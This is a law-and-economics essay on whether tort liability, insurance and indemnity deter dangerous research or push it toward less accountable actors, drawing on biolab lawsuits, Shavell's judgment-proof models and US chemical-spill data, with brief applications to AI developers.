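# Does liability deter dangerous research or move it elsewhere? Evidence from chemicals, biotechnology and nuclear power, applied to frontier AI

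## How liability, insurance and indemnity reach research

Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused. In Britain and the United States, most of it comes from tort law, the largely judge-made rules that let injured people sue for damages even if they had no contract with whoever injured them. Damages compensate the victim. More importantly for research, the prospect of paying them gives anyone planning something dangerous a reason to take other people's losses into account beforehand.

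Research can hurt people who never bought anything from the researcher. A virus can escape from a laboratory, and an AI model can attack a stranger's computer while its developer is still testing it. If courts make the laboratory or developer pay, it may take more care or do less risky work, so that total risk falls, which is called deterrence. But the work may instead go to somebody who is harder to sue, and this relocation can leave the public no safer, or less safe.

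### Who pays, and under which rule

Negligence is the default rule. Under New York law, as the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit set out in *Heath v. EcoHealth Alliance* (2025), a claimant must show that the defendant owed the injured person a duty, breached it and thereby caused the injury. Suppose a laboratory knows that its waste drains leak but puts off the repair, and a virus escapes and kills a neighbour's cattle. The neighbour has a claim, because a reasonable laboratory would have fixed the drains. If the drains were sound and the virus escaped anyway, the neighbour would get nothing under this rule. The duty applies even before a product goes on sale. An analysis in the legal publication Lawfare notes that AI developers owe it while they develop and store their systems as well as when they release them.

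Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. The textbook example is a blasting company whose explosion cracks the house next door. The victim doesn't have to prove carelessness but must still prove that the blasting caused the damage. Maine's highest court adopted strict liability for blasting in the Dyer family's suit against a drilling company, which Open Casebook reprints, but sent the case back because the two sides still disputed causation.

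American courts reserve this kind of strict liability for "abnormally dangerous" activities. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of US law excerpted in Lewis & Clark Law School's *Strict Liability*, sets two conditions. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. Few activities meet both conditions. According to commentary from the Illinois Courts, judges refused the label to a rail shipment of a hazardous chemical through a metropolitan area and to the manufacture of PCBs, a family of toxic industrial compounds. Shavell (2018), an economist at Harvard Law School, found that only the United States uses the common-usage condition to limit strict liability. He argues that courts should consider only dangerousness.

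Product liability covers injuries from defective products. A patient who falls ill from a medicine contaminated at the factory can sue the manufacturer without identifying the employee who made the mistake. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan describes this branch of law as a mix of strict and negligence-like rules. He reports that courts have not settled whether AI models count as products, though one federal trial court has held that a chatbot does.

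A right to damages is worth little if the defendant cannot pay. *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* (Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) reports that many universities insure themselves and could not cover a catastrophe. This makes them judgment-proof, meaning that their assets are too small to pay the damages a court could award. One answer is compulsory insurance. It is a type of financial responsibility requirement, a rule that an actor must hold insurance, a bond or enough assets before starting. Under the paper's proposal, a laboratory that wanted to make a flu virus more transmissible would first have to buy insurance, and the premium would become part of the cost of the grant. A careless laboratory should then pay more than a careful one, if the insurer can tell them apart.

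An indemnity is a promise to pay somebody else's damages. A government that wants a vaccine quickly might promise to cover any damages the manufacturer owes to people the vaccine injures. A liability cap limits the total damages owed. If the cap is $1 billion and the harm is $5 billion, victims or taxpayers bear the other $4 billion. Channelling puts all the liability on one party. If a faulty valve causes a reactor accident, a channelling rule lets victims claim only from the plant's operator, not from the valve's maker. Victims then know whom to sue, but the maker has less reason to test its valves.

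All of these arrangements change who pays for an accident, but they differ in whether researchers still pay more when their work is more dangerous. They do if an insurer inspects the work and adjusts its premiums, but a free indemnity removes that link, and a liability cap removes it for the largest disasters. The US Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which governs nuclear accidents, combines such arrangements. It required reactor operators to buy as much insurance as the market would sell, and a later version makes them jointly cover more than $10 billion beyond their individual policies. Farquhar and colleagues warn that indemnity for all losses above the insurable amount can encourage too much risk. They also point out that operators need not set aside their share of the joint fund in advance, so the whole industry carries a large uninsured risk.

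### Harm before there is a product

Research can cause harm while it is under way, as when a pathogen leaks, a volunteer in a drug trial falls ill, or an AI agent breaks into an outside system during a test. Ordinary liability far more often reaches harm that comes later from something the research produced, such as a drug with an unexpected side effect, a pesticide in the groundwater, or a chatbot that encourages a user's delusions.

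Part of the reason is that product liability requires a sale or distribution. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer that stores a dangerous model carelessly, so that an insider steals it and uses it to kill many people. The developer has not sold or distributed anything, so product liability does not apply and the victims have to prove negligence. Alexander (2025), writing on a blog for lawyers who defend drug and device companies, likewise observed that *Heath* was not a products case, because the dead man had never taken any product connected to the laboratory's research.

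That case and the related suits are the best recent evidence on how American courts treat the research phase. EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit, passed part of a US government grant to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Relatives of people who died of COVID-19 sued it, alleging that the virus had leaked from the institute. No court decided whether it had, because at this stage judges take the plaintiff's factual allegations as true and ask whether they would support a legal claim. The Second Circuit held that they did not. It rejected the negligence claim because the plaintiff's own complaint stated that EcoHealth had no supervision or control over the laboratory, and without control there was no duty. It rejected strict liability because biomedical research is common and valuable and because reasonable care could remove the risk. The plaintiff had based her negligence claim on a lack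 of oversight, and the judges read this as an admission that care would have helped.

In *Golden v EcoHealth Alliance, Inc* (2025), a state ruling from the same month, the Appellate Division, First Department reached the same result, and the New York Court of Appeals left that ruling in place in *Jenny Golden, etc v EcoHealth Alliance Inc* (2026). These rulings concern a funder, and the *Heath* order sets no precedent, so a laboratory that ran the dangerous experiment itself could not count on the same result, though the reasoning would help it. In a related suit, a New York trial judge wrote that laboratory accidents "are rare" and that a laboratory is "an appropriate place" for research. The advocacy group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) quotes the passage and fears that later courts will read it as exempting all research from strict liability. Chatham House (2023)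 found that laboratory accidents still occur regularly and that many are avoidable, which supports the group on the facts.

An English case shows that liability may also exclude indirect losses. In 2007 foot-and-mouth virus escaped from a site at Pirbright in Surrey that housed a government-funded institute and a private vaccine maker. Farmers whose animals the authorities had to slaughter obtained a settlement. Other farmers, who had healthy animals but could not move or sell them under the emergency restrictions, sued and lost, as Old Square Chambers' *D Pride & Partners v. Institute for Animal Health* (2009) recounts (its barristers acted for the institute). The judge assumed negligence for the purposes of the ruling but rejected the claims because the losses were indirect, so they did not fail because negligence was hard to prove, as Farquhar and colleagues suggest. The judge reasoned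 that if these farmers could recover, so could hauliers, slaughterhouses and auctioneers, and there would be no principled place to stop.

The New York courts had a similar worry about unlimited liability in *Golden*. A claim for public nuisance requires an injury different in kind from everyone else's. Infection with a new virus did not qualify, because everybody affected suffers the same kind of injury. This makes the law weakest for the most dangerous research, because the more people a release hurts, the harder it is for any one of them to show the special connection that courts look for.

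None of this makes research immune from liability. The owners of the slaughtered animals received a settlement. Trial volunteers are better placed still, because the people running the trial deal with them directly and insurers already sell cover for such injuries. The gap in doctrine and decided cases is widest for strangers, though it does not show how many claims people bring. Anderson, Epstein and colleagues (2026), in *How Does and Should Tort Liability Affect High-Consequence Life Sciences Research?*, a study for the research organisation RAND, judged that there is limited knowledge about whether any of this changes what scientists do.

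### Where the work can go

An organisation that faces higher liability can take more care, do less of the risky work, stop it, or move it elsewhere. Liability law is meant to encourage more care. Doing less or stopping also lowers risk, but society loses whatever the research would have yielded, and that loss can be large when most of the benefit would go to people other than the researcher. Anyone who watches only the original laboratory can't tell whether the work has stopped or moved.

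To limit its liability, a large company can most readily move a hazardous project into a thinly funded subsidiary, or let a start-up do the work and buy the results. If a court holds the smaller firm liable, claimants can usually collect only what that firm owns.

State, military, non-profit and academic bodies can also take on dangerous research. Many governments allow suits against themselves only on their own terms, and universities may lack the assets to pay damages. These bodies do not always work more safely. The trade publication R&D World describes a $3.6 million US government grant, shared by twelve universities, that came with almost no safety requirements. A student on the project lost three fingers when a sample detonated. The same research group had already had two near-misses, which the university had never formally documented.

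Work can also go to other countries, where a victim may have no practical way to sue. Nothing in the EcoHealth rulings suggests that the non-profit chose Wuhan to avoid liability, but the rulings do give funders a legal reason to stay uninvolved in the research they fund. A funder that inspected the foreign laboratory and directed its experiments would come closer to the "actual control" that creates a duty, and so would face more legal risk than one that sent money without overseeing the work.

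The last destination is activity that is hidden or never released. The US federal policy of May 2024 on dangerous pathogen research covered only federally funded work, LASST noted at the time, so a privately funded laboratory could do much the same experiments with less scrutiny. In AI, a developer can keep a model in-house, where it is doubtful that product liability applies. Evidence can be hidden even when a model is released. Ramakrishnan points out that a developer can log what users do with a model it runs on its own computers. If the attacker used an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, victims will struggle to show which model it was. Because victims must prove causation, developers have a reason to prefer releasing open weights, the riskier option.

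### Telling deterrence from relocation

The expected harm from risky work is the amount of work, times the chance of an accident per unit of work, times the damage an accident does. Suppose a new liability rule lowers expected harm among actors exposed to liability by $\Delta E$, but causes it to rise among less exposed actors by $\Delta L$. Leakage is the ratio $\Delta L/\Delta E$, the share of the risk reduction that reappears elsewhere. The public's gain is the net reduction in expected harm, $\Delta E - \Delta L$. This equals the full $\Delta E$ when leakage is zero and falls to nothing when leakage is 100%. If leakage is above 100%, the rule increases total expected harm.

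Leakage can easily exceed 100%. Suppose a company runs 100 experiments a year, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of releasing something dangerous, for an expected 0.10 releases a year. A new rule leads it to drop 50 of them, which cuts its expected releases to 0.05. A laboratory less exposed to liability picks up 30 of those 50, each with a 2 in 1,000 chance of a release when run there, which adds 0.06. The total number of experiments falls from 100 to 80, but expected releases rise from 0.10 to 0.11. Leakage is 120%, because the 0.06 added at the laboratory is 120% of the 0.05 cut at the company.

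Real differences in safety may be larger than that. According to R&D World, which cites the US Chemical Safety Board, accidents happen ten to fifty times as often in academic laboratories as in the chemical industry. That figure covers everyday accidents and may not apply to rare catastrophes. Still, with a tenfold difference, moving only five of the 50 experiments to the laboratory would cancel the company's entire improvement.

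To separate deterrence from relocation, a study has to measure the amount of risky work, and the danger per unit of it, both where liability increased and where the work may have moved. It also has to identify who faced the new liability and when. Finally, it needs evidence connecting the decline in one place to the growth in the other, such as staff, contracts or projects that can be traced between them, because the growth might have happened anyway.

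Economists would normally estimate the effect of a change in the law by comparing exposed firms with similar unexposed ones, before and after the change. This method overstates deterrence if work moves from the exposed firms to the unexposed ones. In the example, risk falls by 0.05 at the company and rises by 0.06 at the laboratory, so the comparison attributes a reduction of 0.11 to the rule even though total risk rose by 0.01.

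Simpler measures, such as counts of patents, firms or accidents, are less reliable. Patents can fall because researchers gave up, began to keep their results secret, or now file through a foreign affiliate. The number of firms can fall through mergers while the work continues, or rise because large companies are splitting off their riskiest units. Accident counts depend on who reports. In most countries laboratories have no legal duty to report breaches, according to Chatham House, and the reports that do exist understate the problem. Liability can make underreporting worse, because plaintiffs can use a company's record of a known danger as evidence. A liability rule could therefore reduce the number of recorded accidents without preventing any. Because of this concern, Farquhar and colleagues suggested forbidding insurers to raise premiums after a laboratory reports an accident.

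Accident counts are almost useless for estimating the risk of a catastrophe. A laboratory with a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of starting a pandemic and one with a 1 in 10,000 chance will almost certainly both go ten years without starting one. To tell them apart, someone has to inspect the experiments and the containment, and keep inspecting them after other people take over the work.

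## What economic models predict

In most economic models of liability, a firm takes a precaution if it costs less than the damages the firm expects to avoid. The models describe drivers, power companies and chemical plants, and they usually assume that firms know the odds of an accident. Researchers often don't know those odds, so the models are better at predicting the direction of liability's effect on research than its size.

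Suppose a project has a 1% chance of causing an accident that costs strangers $100 million, and the firm can cut that chance to 0.5% by spending $0.3 million on care. Expected harm then falls from $1 million to $0.5 million. The care is worth buying because it lowers the project's total cost, counting both care and expected harm, from $1 million to $0.8 million.

### Care and the amount of risky work

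Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, separated the choice of how carefully to do something from the choice of how much of it to do. Let $x$ be the level of care, $y$ the amount of activity, and $l(x)$ the expected accident losses per unit of activity. Let $a(x,y)$ be what the activity is worth to the person doing it, after the cost of care. Society's net gain is

$$W = a(x,y) - y\,l(x).$$

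Under strict liability, the injurer pays $y\,l(x)$ in expected damages, so its net gain equals society's and it chooses the right levels of care and activity. Under negligence, an injurer who takes the care that the court requires pays no damages. It keeps all of $a(x,y)$ and expands until one more unit of activity brings it no benefit, regardless of the harm to others. Shavell's example is a motorist who drives with due care but takes trips on a whim. In a business, the same thing happens through prices. A careful taxi company owes injured pedestrians nothing under negligence, so its fares don't include the cost of accidents and people take too many rides.

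Suppose the project in the example would earn the firm $0.6 million before it pays for care or damages. A strictly liable firm would drop it, since care and expected damages would come to $0.8 million. Under negligence the firm would go ahead, spend $0.3 million on care and keep the other $0.3 million, although the project would make society $0.2 million worse off.

How much the choice of liability rule matters depends on who gets hurt. Customers who know how risky each seller is will pay less for a riskier product, so sellers take care under any rule, but strangers have no such influence. Shavell proved that no liability rule gets both sides' amount of activity right when victims can also reduce the risk, for instance by walking less near busy roads. Most people whom an escaped virus might infect can do little about the laboratory beforehand, so the simpler model, in which only the injurer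 affects the risk, fits them better.

### When the firm cannot pay

These results assume that the injurer can pay. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, dropped that assumption. A firm with assets $A$ that might cause harm $H$ can lose no more than the smaller of the two, so under strict liability it chooses care to minimise

$$x + p(x)\min(A,H),$$

where $x$ is now the cost of care and $p(x)$ the chance of an accident. If $A$ is well below $H$, the firm takes too little care. It also does too much of the risky work, because the price it faces is too low.

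A firm that could pay the full $100 million might consider moving the project into a subsidiary with $20 million in assets. The parent would take the precaution, at a total expected cost of $0.8 million. With the precaution, the subsidiary would spend $0.3 million and face a 0.5% chance of losing $20 million, for a total expected cost of $0.4 million. Without it, the subsidiary would face a 1% chance of losing $20 million, an expected cost of only $0.2 million, so it skips the precaution.

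The move saves the owners $0.6 million, so it pays whenever separating the work costs less than that. Half the saving is money no longer spent on care, and half is damages that victims will never collect. Expected harm rises from $0.5 million back to $1 million, the same as with no liability. The costs of separation include legal fees, duplicated equipment and the difficulty of supervising work from a distance. A court may also hold the parent liable anyway, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil. If the owners were certain of that, they would gain nothing by moving the work.

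Negligence gives a firm with modest assets a stronger incentive to take care than strict liability does. A careful firm owes nothing under negligence, whereas under strict liability care only halves its chance of paying. In the example, a firm needs more than $60 million in assets before care is worth its cost under strict liability, but only $30 million under negligence. A firm with $40 million would therefore be careful only under negligence, and the $20 million subsidiary would be careless under both rules.

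Later economists disputed parts of this. Shavell treated care as effort, which does not reduce the money available to pay victims. A later paper, *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, finds that when care costs money, strict liability can produce more care than negligence. With accidents this rare, the change is slight. If the $0.3 million comes out of the firm's assets, the strict-liability threshold falls only from $60 million to $59.7 million. T. Randolph Beard argued in 1990 that firms close to insolvency might even take too much care, since an accident would wipe out the money spent on precautions if they kept it. *The Judgment Proof Opportunity* (van ’t Veld, Rausser and Simon, 1997) replied that such a firm would pay out spare cash as dividends, beyond victims' reach, so every dollar spent on care would cost its owners a full dollar. That reply is convincing for a firm whose shareholders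 control its finances, but it applies less to a university or a charity, which has no shareholders to pay.

The same three economists also modelled a whole competitive industry. If large firms have no advantage in production or in preventing accidents, liability favours the smallest firms, because they can go bankrupt instead of paying damages, and only the smallest remain in the industry. Large firms are certain to have the advantage if accidents per unit of output fall at least in proportion to size, so that a firm ten times as large has no more accidents in total. In the model, liability then always leaves society better off, provided the industry stays competitive. If accidents per unit of output fall more slowly than that, the outcome is uncertain, and a slight increase in the size of accidents can change an industry from one large firm to many tiny ones.

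This condition is hard to meet. In the American primary metals industry, workplaces with 50 to 99 workers had an injury rate almost 20 times that of workplaces with 2,500 or more. Van ’t Veld and colleagues calculated that the ratio would have to be at least 25 for the condition to hold, but they thought the evidence inconclusive because they could not see what each firm spent on safety.

They also pointed to oil shipping. After the US Oil Pollution Act of 1990 in effect removed the dollar limits on liability for spills, some shippers prepared to divide their fleets into companies that each owned one tanker. Single-ship companies owned 29.6% of the ocean-going tankers trading with the United States in 1980 and 45.5% in 1991. Most of that period came before the Act, so the increase can't all be a response to it. The arrival of small firms also doesn't prove that anyone is avoiding liability.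 Ringleb and Wiggins found more small firms in hazardous industries after liability rose, but Hamilton (1998), in *Taxation, Fines, and Producer Liability Rules*, showed that new firms can enter for ordinary market reasons even when every firm can pay the damages it owes.

### Compulsory insurance and minimum assets

If the subsidiary must insure against the full $100 million, an insurer that can observe care charges a careful firm $0.5 million and a careless one $1 million. If the insurer cannot observe care, it charges every firm the same premium, so the subsidiary gains nothing from taking care and stops doing so. An insurer that foresees this charges $1 million.

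| Who runs the project | Cost with care | Cost without care | Choice | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm that can pay in full | $0.8m | $1.0m | Care | $0.5m |
| Subsidiary, uninsured | $0.4m | $0.2m | No care | $1.0m |
| Subsidiary, insurer observes care | $0.8m | $1.0m | Care | $0.5m |
| Subsidiary, insurer cannot observe care | $1.3m | $1.0m | No care | $1.0m |

Either kind of insurance removes the reason to relocate, since the subsidiary no longer costs less than the parent. Even when the insurer cannot observe care, insurance prevents projects worth between $0.2 million and $1 million to the subsidiary, which it would run if uninsured. But this depends on letting the parent rely on its own assets. If the law also made the parent buy full cover from an insurer that could not observe care, the parent would stop being careful too, and the requirement would double the expected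 harm.

Insurers can observe some precautions more easily than others. Shavell noted that an insurer can verify a safety device at little cost but will struggle to judge how well a nuclear utility trains its operators. By the same logic, an insurer could inspect a laboratory's air filters more easily than how carefully its researchers work when they are tired.

Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, compared insurance with a simpler rule that bars anyone whose assets fall below a set amount. This rule excludes the people with the least to lose, who would also be the least careful. However, it does not improve the behaviour of those it lets in, and it shuts out some whose work would have been worth the risk. Shavell found that such a rule can help only if the activity's average value to those who do it is less than the harm they would expect to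 cause if they took no care, which in the example means an average value below $1 million. Even then, the best requirement is lower than the full harm, because people whose assets fall slightly short of the full harm already behave almost correctly.

An insurance requirement excludes fewer firms than an asset requirement, because a firm needs only the premium, not the whole $100 million. In Shavell's model, the best insurance requirement always beats the best asset requirement when insurers can observe how much care the firm takes. When they can't, either may be better, because insurance improves decisions about whether to do the work but weakens care. Which is better then depends on how much care reduces the risk.

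Some worthwhile projects may still be unable to afford the premium. A company can often borrow against its future profits, so Shavell thought full compulsory cover suited firms better than individuals, provided that insurers can observe how much care firms take. But a university laboratory cannot borrow against benefits that will go mainly to the public.

### Leakage when displaced work is more dangerous

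The parent and subsidiary did the same amount of work. More often, exposed actors cut back and only part of the work reappears elsewhere. Suppose they cut $R$ units of activity, and $D$ units reappear among less exposed actors, where each unit is $\rho$ times as hazardous. Let $K$ be the extra risk reduction from greater care on the work that stays, measured in the same units. The leakage ratio $\Delta L/\Delta E$ then becomes

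$$\text{leakage} = \frac{\rho D}{R + K}.$$

Suppose actors exposed to liability cut 40 units of research, each carrying one unit of risk. If 25 of those units move to actors who are twice as hazardous, and care on the remaining work does not change, leakage is $2 \times 25/40$, or 125%. Total risk rises by 10 units, although total research falls by 15. With these amounts, the liability rule stops reducing total risk once the new actors are 1.6 times as hazardous as the old ones.

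The result can reverse if the exposed actors take more care. If they still do 60 units but halve the hazard of each, $K$ is 30 and leakage falls to 50/70, about 71%.

The *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, uses the same ratio for climate policies that cover only some countries. Fowlie and Reguant warn in *Challenges in the Measurement of Leakage Risk* that these gaps in coverage can offset the cuts in emissions. Calculations in tonnes of carbon dioxide need no $\rho$, because a tonne does the same damage wherever it is emitted.

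Leakage can occur even if no one moves a project. According to the IPCC's report, when some countries burn less fossil fuel, its price drops and others may burn more. Similarly, if one group of employers stopped competing for scarce scientists, other employers might hire more of them. But researchers also copy each other, so a cutback at the leading laboratories could slow everyone else down, an effect missing from the carbon models. $D$ would then be small or even negative. Determining which effect is larger requires empirical evidence that the models don't provide.

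### Does full liability stop too much research?

Innovators rarely collect all the benefits of what they discover. Other firms imitate it, later scientists build on it, and users often gain more than they pay. If innovators must still pay for all the harm, they will abandon some projects that society would want.

Suppose a project would bring society $10 million, of which the innovator would collect $2 million, and would cost $1.5 million to run on top of the accident costs in the running example. A strictly liable firm that could pay in full would expect to lose $0.3 million, so it would drop the project, even though the project is worth $7.7 million to society after all costs. The $20 million subsidiary would go ahead and expect to make $0.3 million, because its inability to pay in full keeps its expected accident costs to $0.2 million.

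The economist James Buchanan argued in 1969 that charging a monopolist in full for its pollution can make matters worse, because a monopolist already sells too little. Van 't Veld and colleagues asked whether market power might also offset the harm done by firms that escape damages through bankruptcy. They found that it never fully does, and that a firm with market power that can escape damages this way either takes too little care or charges too much.

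The reply to the over-deterrence argument is that innovators also escape part of the harm they cause. They do too much when the harm they escape exceeds the benefits they fail to capture, and too little when it is smaller. Another project with the same costs might bring society only $2 million, all of which the innovator collects. The subsidiary would again make $0.3 million and go ahead, but society would lose $0.5 million. The two projects would look identical in the subsidiary's accounts. Weak liability makes both profitable because the relief it gives depends on what the firm owns, not on how widely the benefits spread, and it also removes the firm's reason to take care.

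A negligence rule is a better compromise than an empty subsidiary. A solvent firm would spend $0.3 million on care, owe nothing further and make $0.2 million on either project, so it would still run the bad one, but carefully. It would be more precise to keep strict liability and pay for the wider benefits directly. With a $0.5 million grant for the valuable project, a careful, fully liable firm would make $0.2 million. The other project would get no grant, so it would stop. But the funder must recognise the valuable project in advance. If nobody can, there is a stronger case for exempting careful researchers from some liability.

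### Long delays and very large harms

A firm that could pay damages today may no longer exist when the victims sue. Suppose harm takes twenty years to appear, and the firm has an even chance of surviving that long with its assets intact. Ignoring interest, taking the precaution today reduces the firm's expected damages by $0.25 million rather than $0.5 million. That is less than the $0.3 million the precaution costs, so the firm skips it.

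Owners can also avoid liability by closing the firm early. Mason and Swanson (1996), in *Long-term Liability and the Choice of Liquidation*, modelled a company that earns money in one period and may face a large claim in the next. The owners can take out the profits, sell the equipment and close before the claim arrives. Mason and Swanson call this looting, a term borrowed from work on failed American savings banks. The looting firm spends nothing on care because, unlike the $20 million subsidiary, it will have no assets left to lose by the time anyone can sue.

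Looting pays best when the equipment is not very productive, when the owners can resell it for close to its full value, and when care does little to reduce the harm. In one of Mason and Swanson's simulations, with a claim after about twenty years, looting became the most profitable strategy once the owners would lose less than about 15% of the equipment's value by selling it. The simulation's inputs were illustrative, but toxic waste disposal in the United States fits the pattern. Operators needed little more than leased land, and they abandoned an estimated 10,000 sites that had cost more than $100 billion to clean up.

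Mason and Swanson contrasted these operators with oil companies, whose rigs and tankers are too profitable to abandon. But the single-ship companies show that a firm can stay in an industry and still divide itself up so that little is at stake in any one accident. A research organisation with expensive facilities and a valuable name has reasons to stay, while one whose main asset is a team of scientists could close and reopen under another name much more cheaply.

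The owners of a looted firm deliberately leave it without assets to pay damages, so the money has to be secured before the firm begins operating. Mason and Swanson recommended requiring the firm to post a bond at that stage or buy insurance that would remain in force after it closed. American waste law already required a thirty-year financial undertaking before a site could be licensed.

Liability deters less when the damages could exceed what a company can pay, even if claims arrive at once. Suppose a company worth $50 billion could cause a $1 trillion disaster. A precaution that cuts the chance of disaster by a tenth of a percentage point is worth $1 billion to society but only $50 million to the company. The company also has no financial reason to keep a $1 trillion disaster down to $100 billion, since either would bankrupt it. At this scale every firm is judgment-proof, meaning it can't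 pay the damages in full, and insurers have finite assets too.

Shavell suggested safety regulation and criminal penalties for such cases, because neither depends on what the firm owns. But regulators must know which precautions to require, and a firm that complies still does not pay for the remaining risk, so it will do too much of the dangerous work.

### When to expect each outcome

The models predict different results under different conditions:

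- Firms take more care and keep the work where it is when they can pay for most of the harm, expect to exist when victims sue, and would spend more on separating the work than they would save.
- Work moves and the risk returns when separation is cheap and the new operator has few assets and no insurance. Total risk rises if $\rho D$ is greater than $R + K$.
- Compulsory insurance prevents that move, but it produces careful work only if insurers can observe care and charge for it.
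- Valuable research stops when a solvent innovator must pay for nearly all the harm, captures little of the benefit, and has no grant or other payment to make up the difference.
- Liability changes little when the harm far exceeds what anyone could pay, or arrives after the owners have emptied the firm.

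## Pollution, accident and company data from the chemical industry

The American chemical industry is a good place to test these predictions. Its factories have to report many of their spills and toxic emissions, and legislatures and courts have, on known dates, changed who pays for the damage, often in some states but not others. Economists have used the records to study whether firms take more care when they have to pay, and whether they hand hazardous work to subsidiaries or small companies.

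### Small firms in hazardous industries

A worker who breathes in a carcinogen may not fall ill for decades. If many people worked in the same plant, the damages can be enormous, but the employer has had decades to avoid them. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) argued in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards* that large manufacturers have an incentive to split off the dangerous stage of production into a separate small company, which sells the result back to them. By the time its workers sue, that company may have closed or own very little.

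Something like this happened with the pesticide Kepone. Alberini and Austin (1999), in *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, describe how Allied Chemical subcontracted production in 1973 to Life Sciences Products, a small firm owned and run by two former Allied employees. Life Sciences was to buy its raw materials from Allied and sell the Kepone back to it. Kepone dust covered the plant's floor, and emissions occasionally stopped the traffic outside. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) fined Life Sciences $3.8 million, but the firm was worth only $32 by then and never paid. The staff and the contracts connect Allied to Life Sciences, but they don't show that Allied moved the work because of liability. Allied was also discharging Kepone illegally into the James River, so it isn't clear how much more dangerous the work became after the move.

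To see how common such arrangements are, Ringleb and Wiggins studied the entry of small firms across the US economy between 1967 and 1980. During that period, new rules made employers liable for more of the slow-developing diseases that toxic substances caused in their workers. Especially large numbers of small companies entered the industries with the most potential liability of this kind. In a 2002 reprint, they described the changes in entry as substantial and suggested that divestiture may be a significant problem.

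But they measured the entry of firms, not illness, and the market forces that Hamilton described could also have brought new firms in. Suppose every firm can pay its damages, and an accident at a firm with output $y$ does damage of $b + \beta y^2$, where $b$ is fixed and $\beta y^2$ grows faster than output. Each firm's cost per unit is then lowest at an output of $\sqrt{b/\beta}$. If courts start to award four times as much for the part that grows, $\beta$ quadruples and each firm halves its output. Unless total sales also fall by half, new firms can enter. No firm in this model escapes liability, and all of them become safer.

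Hamilton's model shows only that this could have happened. The entry figures fit an industry that is moving its risks to new firms as well as one that is reducing them. To tell which happened, we would need to know whether the new firms could pay damages, whether they did work that larger firms had given up, and whether more of their workers fell ill.

### State clean-up laws and chemical spills

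Congress passed the Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act (CERCLA), known as Superfund, in 1980. Two years earlier, chemicals had seeped out of Love Canal, an old industrial landfill in Niagara Falls, New York, and President Carter had ordered an evacuation. The Act lets the EPA charge the owners and operators of a contaminated site, and the firms that sent waste there, for cleaning it up. The liability is strict, and if several firms polluted a site and nobody can separate their shares, any one of them can owe the whole cost.

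These costs are large enough to bankrupt a polluter. Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, cite an average cost of $43 million per site on the EPA's priority list. They also list three companies, Lyondell, Asarco and Chemtura, that faced EPA claims of between $2.1 billion and $4.8 billion. All three filed for bankruptcy, and the EPA recovered a fraction of its claims.

CERCLA can also encourage firms to keep hazardous work in-house, because a firm that sends its waste to a careless contractor may have to pay for the contractor's site. Alberini and Austin note that the firms producing hazardous waste manage over 95% of it on their own premises. Large companies often do so hoping to supervise it better and avoid badly run disposal sites. Liability that stays with the waste's producer gives a wealthy firm a reason to keep the work or choose its contractors carefully. In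 the Kepone case, by contrast, the fine fell on a subcontractor that couldn't pay.

The states have their own clean-up laws for less serious sites, which allow a comparison that the federal Act does not. Strict liability applied in 27 states in 1987 and in 40 by 1995. The other states had to prove negligence. Alberini and Austin compared the two groups over this period, using EPA records of chemical accidents at industrial plants. Because the records often omitted the amount spilled, Alberini and Austin counted the people injured, who averaged about 13 per state per year. They controlled for the number of large and small plants, the amount of hazardous waste, population density, and the activity of state lawyers and courts.

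States with strict liability had more than twice as many injuries as otherwise similar states that relied on negligence. When Alberini and Austin allowed for permanent differences between states, the gap shrank to about 40%. Their earlier paper, Alberini and Austin (1998), *Strict Liability as a Deterrent in Toxic Waste Management*, examined the number of spills of particular chemicals. For halogenated solvents, the liability rule did not help explain the number of spills once the number and type of factories were taken into account. Acids, ammonia and chlorine spilled more often in the strict-liability states, and small firms there caused a disproportionate share of the spills.

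Strict liability may have made firms less careful. The insurance industry told government auditors in 1987 that strict liability gave firms less reason to take care, since they would have to pay however careful they were. The models in the previous section imply the opposite for a firm that can pay, because care still reduces its chance of an accident. But states may also have adopted strict liability because they already had many accidents. To test this, Alberini and Austin first estimated how likely each state was to adopt it, given the state's earlier spills and injuries, mix of plants, residents' education and politics. States with more past spills and injuries were much more likely to adopt it.

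When they replaced each state's actual law with this estimated likelihood, the result reversed, and a state with strict liability would have about half as many injuries as a comparable state without it. In a separate comparison among strict-liability states, injuries fell by about 10% for every five years the rule had been in force. A later version, Austin and Alberini (2001), *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, reported that strict liability made spills both rarer and less severe, but again only after allowing for the reasons states adopted it.

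The sign of this result depends on a statistical correction, which requires something that changes a state's law without otherwise affecting its injuries. Past accidents are a poor choice, because a state whose plants leaked last year probably has leaky plants this year. This flaw would tend to make strict liability look worse than it is, so it doesn't explain away the benefit, but it does make the size of the benefit hard to trust. Alberini and Austin also couldn't compute the standard errors that the method calls for, so they used simpler ones. The regression that produced the 10% decline didn't account for nationwide trends, though another of their regressions found no clear trend. On balance, these studies are moderate evidence that strict liability reduced accidents, but weak evidence for any particular estimate of how much.

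### Did the spills move to small firms?

Alberini and Austin also examined whether injuries were linked to the number of small or larger plants under each liability rule. Small plants, defined as those with fewer than 20 employees, made up about two-thirds of all manufacturing plants but only about 2% of the value of shipments. In strict-liability states, having 1% more small plants was associated with 1.24% more injuries, while the number of larger plants made no difference. In negligence states, injuries were 1.73% higher with 1% more larger plants, and the number of small plants made no clear difference.

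The 1999 paper took this as support for the idea that large firms had spun off risky processes or delegated them to small ones, and it described the practice as fairly widespread. The more cautious 2001 version suggested that small firms, which are only partly exposed to liability, may have specialised in riskier processes, but that their number had not necessarily grown. This fits poorly with a wave of new spin-offs, though existing small firms could still have taken on dangerous work that larger firms gave up.

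The same pattern could appear even if no work moved. If strict liability makes wealthy firms more careful, the number of large plants would stop predicting injuries. Small plants could also become more dangerous, because a firm of modest means, as the judgment-proof calculation showed, may take care under negligence but not under strict liability.
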